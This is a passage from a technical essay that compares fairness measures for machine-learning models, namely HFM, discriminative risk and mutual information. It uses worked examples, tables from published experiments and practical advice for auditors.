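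HFM has no finite value when D(predictions) or D(labels) is zero. If only D(predictions) is zero, the score is minus infinity, which would count as perfectly fair. If only D(labels) is zero, the score is plus infinity. If both are zero, the ratio is 0/0 and HFM is undefined. Exact counterparts for everyone are unlikely in data with many detailed features, but they can easily occur in a large dataset with a few yes-or-no features.

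### Changing the attribute and predicting again

Discriminative risk asks whether a prediction would change if the model received a different sex or race for the same person. Bian (2023), in *Improving Fairness with Ensemble Combination*, defines it as

DR = (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ, aᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ, ãᵢ)]

where f is the model, xᵢ are person i's non-sensitive features, aᵢ are the sensitive attributes and ãᵢ are the altered ones. The bracket counts 1 if the prediction changes and 0 if it doesn't. For each attribute, a member of a disadvantaged group receives the privileged group's value. A member of the privileged group receives one of the other values at random.

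Suppose an employer invites men who score at least 50 on a test and women who score at least 60. Changing an applicant's sex changes the decision only if the score is at least 50 but below 60. If 12% of applicants have such scores, discriminative risk is 12%.

The measure is an average over everyone, so its sampling error depends on the total number of people, not the size of each subgroup. Bian shows that, in a sample of n people, a given model's true risk exceeds its observed risk by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 people and δ = 5%, this bound is 3.9 percentage points.

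Small groups can also influence discriminative risk more than they influence measures that weight groups by size. Suppose half of all people belong to the privileged group and there are four other groups, one of which makes up 1% of the population. A model rejects everyone in that small group and accepts everyone else. Altering the attribute changes the decision for the small group (1%) and for the quarter of privileged people who are assigned that group's value (12.5% of the population), so discriminative risk is 13.5%. Subgroup unfairness, which multiplies the group's deviation by its share of the population, is only about 0.01.

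The auditor has to specify which group is privileged, and others may dispute that choice. Bian and You discuss Asian Americans, who have a higher median income than white Americans. They argue that income alone doesn't determine who is privileged, and that assuming a single privileged group is still a useful starting point.

### What the altered data leave out

Discriminative risk is measured by changing only the sensitive attributes, so it is zero for any model that doesn't use them directly. Given résumés like those that Tan and colleagues generated, such a model could reject most members of an ethnic group because of the languages they list, and changing the recorded ethnicity would not affect any decision. Bian therefore calls a value of zero "necessary but not sufficient" for fairness.

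Counterfactual fairness is a stricter idea that concerns what the prediction would be if the person had belonged to another group from the start. Their education or income might then also have been different, so assessing it requires a causal model of how these inputs depend on the attribute. Bian compared the two ideas on law school data and found a discriminative risk of about zero for three models intended to be counterfactually fair. One of them left out the sensitive attributes, so its score had to be zero and is no evidence that the measure reflects counterfactual fairness.

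Whether fairness requires zero discriminative risk depends on how fairness is defined. For example, if a test underrates women by ten points, an employer might correct for this with a cut-off of 50 for women and 60 for men. If the groups are otherwise alike, the correction produces equal acceptance rates, but discriminative risk is positive because the employer uses sex to decide.

With several attributes, discriminative risk depends on whether the auditor changes them together or one at a time. In the extreme checkerboard, only orange men and green women receive invitations. Changing both sex and race turns an orange man into a green woman, who is also invited, and a green man into an orange woman, who is also rejected. No decision changes, so discriminative risk is zero. Changing only sex, or only race, reverses every decision and gives a risk of 100%. Bian's formula replaces the whole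 list of attributes, so an auditor should also test each attribute alone.

### How reliable are the reported risks?

In the experiments with HFM, the LightGBM models had discriminative risks of 52% on Ricci, 34% on Credit, 15% on Adult, 36% for reoffending and 0.2% for violent reoffending. For each dataset with two sensitive attributes, the reported risk and its standard deviation are the same for both attributes. This would be very unlikely if the researchers had altered one attribute at a time, so they probably altered both together.

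The Ricci figure probably comes from a difference other than race between the altered and original records, such as the scaling of the exam scores. After the alteration, accuracy fell to 47.4% and the F1 score to 0.643, exactly the values that result from predicting promotion for all 95 people when 45 of them were promoted. If race were the cause, changing it would have turned every predicted rejection into a promotion, for white candidates as well as for the others. Checking the code that produced the figures could settle the question.

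The researchers used altered data to validate both measures. Bian found that the change in accuracy after the alteration correlates more strongly with discriminative risk than with three group fairness measures, including the parity gap. But accuracy can change only for people whose predictions change, so the change in accuracy cannot exceed discriminative risk, and some of the correlation follows from how the two quantities are defined. Average HFM correlated about half as strongly with the change in accuracy. This is weak support for average HFM, because the change may partly reflect errors in the altered data.

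### Can a vote among models lower the risk?

Bian also uses discriminative risk to study ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. An alteration can reverse the outcome of a vote only if enough individual votes change. If 11 models vote 8 to 3, at least three have to switch. For an ensemble in which a proportion η of people have a winning margin below γ₀, the simplest bound is

DR(ensemble) ≤ (2/γ₀) × average DR of the models + η

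The margin is a share of all votes and cannot exceed 1, so this limit is always at least twice the models' average risk. The limit therefore cannot prove that voting makes predictions fairer.

Another bound replaces the average risk with the probability that two randomly chosen models both change their prediction for the same person, and replaces 2/γ₀ with 4/γ₀². Suppose 100 equally weighted models each have a risk of 2%, their changes are independent, and γ₀ is 0.5. The limit is then about 1% plus η, which is lower than the models' 2% risk if fewer than about 1% of people have narrow margins. However, models trained on the same data often share biases, so their changes are far from independent.

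## Is mutual information itself a measure of discrimination?

InfoFair trains a model whose output carries little information about the joint attribute. Bian and colleagues, who designed the distance-based measure HFM, object that InfoFair and a second training method, MultiFair, are "not quantitative measures that directly evaluate the discrimination level of ML models".

### The objection

Spelled out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

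1. A measure of discrimination assigns a level of discrimination to any trained model.
2. InfoFair takes data and a learning algorithm and delivers a new model. It doesn't assign a level of discrimination to that model or to any other.
3. Therefore InfoFair is not a measure of discrimination.

The argument is valid and both premises hold. Premise 1 is a reasonable definition, and premise 2 agrees with Kang and colleagues' problem statement, which gives InfoFair's output as a set of revised predictions. An employer cannot use InfoFair to find out how unfair an existing model is, because InfoFair would replace that model with another. InfoFair does estimate mutual information during training, but this estimate is no substitute for a measure of unfairness, because a poor adversary can push it far below zero.

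The way Kang and colleagues ran their experiments also supports the objection. They chose among trained models by how well each reduced bias on validation data, and reported the results as average imparity, the average gap between pairs of subgroups. They did not report the mutual information of any finished model.

### The penalty as a score

The objection is about a training method. Whether the quantity that the method penalises could serve as a measure is a separate question. An auditor can run any model on people it wasn't trained on, count the decisions in each subgroup and put the frequencies into the formula. For the imaginary university whose admission rates differ by gender and race, the calculation is:

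| Subgroup | Admission rate | Share of applicants | Divergence from overall rate (nats) | Share × divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange women | 93.1% | 12.4% | 0.065 | 0.0081 |
| Orange men | 86.7% | 38.6% | 0.014 | 0.0055 |
| Green women | 73.0% | 37.6% | 0.015 | 0.0058 |
| Green men | 68.8% | 11.4% | 0.037 | 0.0043 |
| Everyone | 80.3% | 100% | | 0.0237 |

The university's score is 0.0237 nats. With four subgroups and 700 applicants, chance alone would produce about 0.002 nats on average, so most of the score reflects real differences.

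This calculation needs only decisions and attributes. *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan, 2020) recommends such measures for auditing because they work even when the system is a black box or a person making decisions by hand. Monnier and colleagues use mutual information this way to report MIFair's results, as Kamishima and colleagues did in 2012 with the Prejudice Remover. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a survey, lists mutual information among the standard fairness measures, but it is still rarely used. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) counts only four uses of Kamishima and colleagues' index or its normalised form.

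Bian and colleagues' treatment of statistical parity supports this reply. They write that parity in its original form is not a quantitative measure either, and they derive two scores from it, the largest deviation of a subgroup's rate from the overall rate and the sum of all the deviations. The same step turns the condition of zero information into a score. The objection therefore holds against InfoFair but not against mutual information.

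Premise 1 is easy to satisfy, though, because any formula that returns a number for every model will do. Choosing a good formula is harder, and there is no benchmark to check it against. Bian and colleagues concede that nobody knows the true level of discrimination in real models.

### A benchmark with known levels

Žliobaitė (2015) created such a benchmark artificially in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*. She generated 10,000 people at a time, each with a random score and a random group. To add discrimination at level d, she reassigned the groups of a fraction d of the people so that the regular group had the highest scores and the protected group the lowest. A fixed share of all the people, those with the best scores, then received the favourable decision.

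She advises against using mutual information to quantify discrimination, for three reasons:

- It depends on the sizes of the groups and on the overall acceptance rate.
- It is not linear, so it understates medium levels of discrimination.
- It has no sign, so it cannot distinguish discrimination from reverse discrimination.

In Žliobaitė's example of the first problem, the protected group makes up 90% of the population and the overall acceptance rate is 90%. Discrimination is highest when everyone in the regular group is accepted and only members of the protected group are rejected. The acceptance rates are then 100% and 88.9%, a gap of only 11 points. Mutual information is 0.011 nats, or 0.034 after normalisation to a range from 0 to 1. She prefers the normalised difference, which divides the gap by the largest gap possible at that acceptance rate and so gives this case the maximum score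 of 1.

The benchmark favours the normalised difference by construction. If a fraction d of the people is sorted by group, the expected gap is d times the largest possible gap, so the normalised difference equals d. Giving an 11-point gap the maximum score makes sense only if discrimination means how consistently one group comes first. If it means how much worse a person's chances are, the 11-point gap itself is a better measure. The normalised difference also compares only two groups, so it would need an aggregation rule for a joint attribute.

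The second problem, non-linearity, is easy to correct. When two groups of equal size have rates of 75% and 25%, the gap is 50 points but normalised information is 0.19. For groups of equal size, √(2I), with I in nats, gives the approximate gap, which here is 51 points. Ranking models doesn't require this correction, because taking a square root never changes which of two models scores higher.

### Which group, and which outcome?

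A more serious limitation is that mutual information has no sign. If a model invites 56% of men and 44% of women, the score is 0.0072 nats, and swapping the two rates doesn't change it. With many subgroups, a single sign couldn't describe the result anyway, but an auditor would still want to know which ones are disadvantaged.

The separate terms of the sum can help identify the harmed group. In the admissions data, green men diverge from the overall rate more than twice as much as green women do, and the admission rates show that both groups are below average. But after each divergence is multiplied by the group's share, green women contribute more to the total than green men. The largest contribution comes from orange women, the group with the highest admission rate. An auditor looking for the harmed group should therefore use the unweighted divergences and the direction of each deviation.

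Mutual information also does not depend on which outcomes are better. Žliobaitė points out that discrimination can occur only where some outcomes are superior to others, and gives the example of a company that sorts its customers into gold, silver and bronze. Suppose the company has equal numbers of men and women, and gives gold to every man and silver to every woman. The mutual information between sex and outcome is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and it stays the same if the women receive bronze instead. Her summary of measures marks mutual information as directly applicable to ordered outcomes. It can be calculated for them, but their order does not affect the result.

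### A rank reversal

Mutual information weights each subgroup by its size, so it can rank the model with the wider gap as fairer. Acceptance rates of 45% and 55% in two equal halves of a population give 0.0050 nats, while the rare-subgroup example, with its 40-point gap, gives only 0.0037 nats.

The same reversal can occur within one population. Suppose that men and women of the majority each make up 49.5% of applicants and that a minority makes up 1%:

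| | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|
| Majority men | 55% | 50% |
| Majority women | 45% | 50% |
| Minority | 50% | 10% |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.0050 | 0.0037 |
| Subgroup unfairness γ | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| Largest gap | 10 points | 40 points |
| Lowest-to-highest ratio | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Differential fairness ε | 0.20 | 1.61 |

Model R is fairer by mutual information and γ, which both weight by size. Model Q is fairer by the other three scores and passes the 80% rule, which Model R fails badly.

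Both rankings have a rationale. Among 100,000 applicants, majority women receive about 2,500 fewer invitations under Model Q than they would at the overall rate, and the minority receives about 400 fewer under Model R. The disadvantaged group therefore loses more invitations in total under Model Q, but the harm to each disadvantaged person is far greater under Model R. Someone who regards discrimination as a wrong to individuals will find the ranking by mutual information hard to accept.

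The weighting follows from what mutual information was designed to express. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues explain that it is the average gain of an adversary who guesses the sensitive attribute and incurs a logarithmic penalty for errors. That makes it a natural measure of privacy. A prediction that singles out 1% of people helps such an adversary little on average, however badly it treats them. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues say they chose mutual information mainly because it is tractable, and acknowledge that it has drawbacks as a measure of fairness.

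### No natural threshold

An auditor also has to decide how high a score is acceptable. For ratios of acceptance rates, US guidelines give a figure of 0.8, which *A Normative approach to Attest Digital Discrimination* (2020) adopts for its test of indirect discrimination. For normalised mutual information, the paper had no such precedent and uses 0.6 as the sign of a strong correlation. If an auditor applied 0.6 to decisions about two groups of equal size, with an overall acceptance rate of 50%, the groups' acceptance rates would have to be about 92% and 8% to reach the threshold.

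No fixed number of nats could reproduce the 80% rule either. If two groups of equal size have acceptance rates of 50% and 40%, the ratio is 0.8 and the mutual information is 0.0051 nats. At rates of 5% and 4%, the ratio is the same, but the mutual information is only 0.0003 nats. An auditor who wants a limit in nats has to start from the largest acceptable gap and convert it, using the size of the smallest subgroup the limit should protect.

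### Scores on different scales

Monnier and colleagues warn in a footnote that raw mutual information values for different fairness criteria are not generally comparable, but they compare them in their results section. Their unpenalised model on the Adult income data scored 0.0037 for statistical parity, 0.0029 for equal opportunity and 0.0019 for equal accuracy, and they conclude from these values that it was less biased in accuracy than in its rate of favourable predictions.

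In a footnote, they suggest dividing each score by the entropy of the outcome that the criterion equalizes. Suppose the model predicts a high income for 20% of people, identifies 60% of high earners and is right 85% of the time, which are plausible figures for this dataset. The normalized scores are 0.0074 for parity, 0.0043 for equal opportunity and 0.0045 for equal accuracy. The conclusion about accuracy and parity still holds, and Monnier and colleagues also found support for it in the pairwise gaps, but the difference between equal opportunity and equal accuracy almost disappears.

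Normalisation brings a choice of its own. In the extreme checkerboard, where the model invites all orange men and green women and nobody else, three common versions give different results:

| Divide the information by | Score | A score of 1 means that |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the joint attribute | 0.50 | the decision reveals the subgroup |
| Square root of the product of both entropies | 0.71 | each determines the other |
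| Entropy of the decision | 1.00 | the subgroup determines the decision |

Steinberg and colleagues divide mutual information by the entropy of the attribute, so that a score of 1 means maximal unfairness. With a yes-or-no decision and many subgroups, no model can reach that score. For 40 subgroups of equal size, the highest possible score is 0.19, because one yes-or-no decision is not enough to identify which subgroup a person belongs to. Dividing by the entropy of the decision suits a joint attribute better, since the score reaches 1 when subgroup membership fully determines the decision.

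### Many groups and many kinds of prediction

The main advantage of mutual information as a score is that, of the nine measures in Žliobaitė's summary, it is the only one that applies directly to every type of attribute and outcome. Most of the others compare two groups, so an auditor with more groups must choose which pairs to compare and how to combine the results. With only two groups, mutual information and these measures tend to agree. In the experiments of *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, the parity gap rose with the information about the sensitive attribute in the representation.

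Mutual information also distinguishes patterns that the largest gap treats as equal. Four of the hypothetical models in the discussion of aggregation rules have a lowest rate of 10% and a highest rate of 90%:

| Subgroup rates (%) | Largest gap | Summed deviation | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 10, 10 | 80 | 160 | 0.37 |
| 90, 90, 90, 10 | 80 | 120 | 0.29 |
| 90, 63, 37, 10 | 80 | 106 | 0.20 |
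| 90, 50, 50, 10 | 80 | 80 | 0.18 |

When subgroups are equal in size, mutual information ranks these models in the same order as summed deviation. On real models, where subgroup sizes differ, its ranking can agree with those of other rules instead. In *Beyond Base Metric*, Monnier and colleagues found that the support vector classifier that ranked fairest by largest gap was also fairest by mutual information.

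Steinberg and colleagues extend the score to continuous predictions, such as insurance premiums. They train a classifier to estimate the probability ρ(a | s) that a person with prediction s belongs to group a, and then calculate

I ≈ (1/n) Σ ln [ρ(aᵢ | sᵢ) / p(aᵢ)]

where p(aᵢ) is the share of person i's group. In a simulation with 1,000 people, normalised information was close to zero for fair predictions and 0.08 when the predictions for one group were more spread out. The conditional version for equalized odds gave 0.32 in the second case. A comparison of average predictions can miss such a difference.

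Steinberg and colleagues admit that when the classifier fails, it is hard to tell whether the predictions are fair or the classifier is a poor model of the data. An adversary has the same weakness. An auditor who has only yes-or-no decisions can avoid this problem by counting the decisions each group receives.

### Two methods, each better by its own score

Monnier and colleagues compared MIFair with the kernel density method of Cho and colleagues, which penalises the summed deviation of subgroup rates. They used 20 subgroups formed by sex and race in the Adult data and averaged five runs. The fairness weight appears here as a share of its maximum:

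| Method and weight | Accuracy | Summed deviation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 84.6% | 1.10 | 0.0283 |
| MIFair, 0.5 | 83.4% | 0.610 | 0.029 |
| MIFair, 0.75 | 82.7% | 0.541 | 0.012 |
| MIFair, 0.9 | 78.8% | 0.191 | 0.0045 |
| Kernel method, 0.5 | 76.0% | 0.021 | 0.32 |
| Kernel method, 0.75 | 67.6% | 0.086 | 0.035 |
| Kernel method, 0.9 | 60.2% | 0.081 | 0.0054 |

At every weight, MIFair had the lower mutual information and the kernel method had the lower summed deviation, so the last two columns rank the methods in opposite order. Monnier and colleagues expected this, and warn that judging both methods by a single type of score would favour the method built on that type.

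MIFair was much more accurate, but the settings make the comparison uneven. Predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time, with a summed deviation and mutual information of zero. That does better in every column than the kernel method at weights of 0.75 and 0.9. The table therefore gives little information about how well the kernel method can perform at milder settings.

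Under the reverse bound, the figures 0.021 and 0.32 in the first kernel row cannot describe the same yes-or-no decisions. Averaging over five runs doesn't explain the mismatch. The summed deviation in any single run can be at most 5 × 0.021 = 0.105, so no two subgroups in that run can be more than 10.5 points apart, and its mutual information can be at most about 0.12 nats. The figure of 0.32 may be a misprint, or Monnier and colleagues may have calculated it from predicted probabilities instead of decisions.

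The first MIFair row is also odd. At half the maximum weight, the penalty nearly halved the summed deviation, but mutual information, which it was meant to reduce, rose slightly.

### Choosing a tool for each task

Mutual information and the related chi-square measure are good choices for training because they cover every combination of the chosen attributes, extend to many classes and give an optimiser a usable gradient. After training, the developer should recalculate the score from decisions about people outside the training data, since the value computed during training can be badly wrong.

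Mutual information can also help a developer choose among finished models if all of them are tested on the same people and by the same criterion, because differences of scale then don't affect the comparison. The developer should also report the largest gap, since the two measures can disagree, as they do for Models Q and R, and should include a constant prediction for comparison.

An auditor who must decide whether a model is acceptable needs subgroup rates, the gaps or ratios between them, and confidence intervals for the rates. People can debate whether a 10-point gap is tolerable, and the 80% rule applies to ratios. Other measures are narrower. HFM measures what a model adds to the inequality already in the recorded outcomes, and discriminative risk shows whether changing the recorded attribute changes the decision. Neither can replace the rates, and HFM can miss a checkerboard that mutual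 information detects.

To find the group harmed, the auditor has to look at the subgroups one by one, starting with the lowest rates and without weighting by size. If a subgroup has too few members for a useful confidence interval, no formula can settle whether the model harms it, and the auditor needs more data about it.
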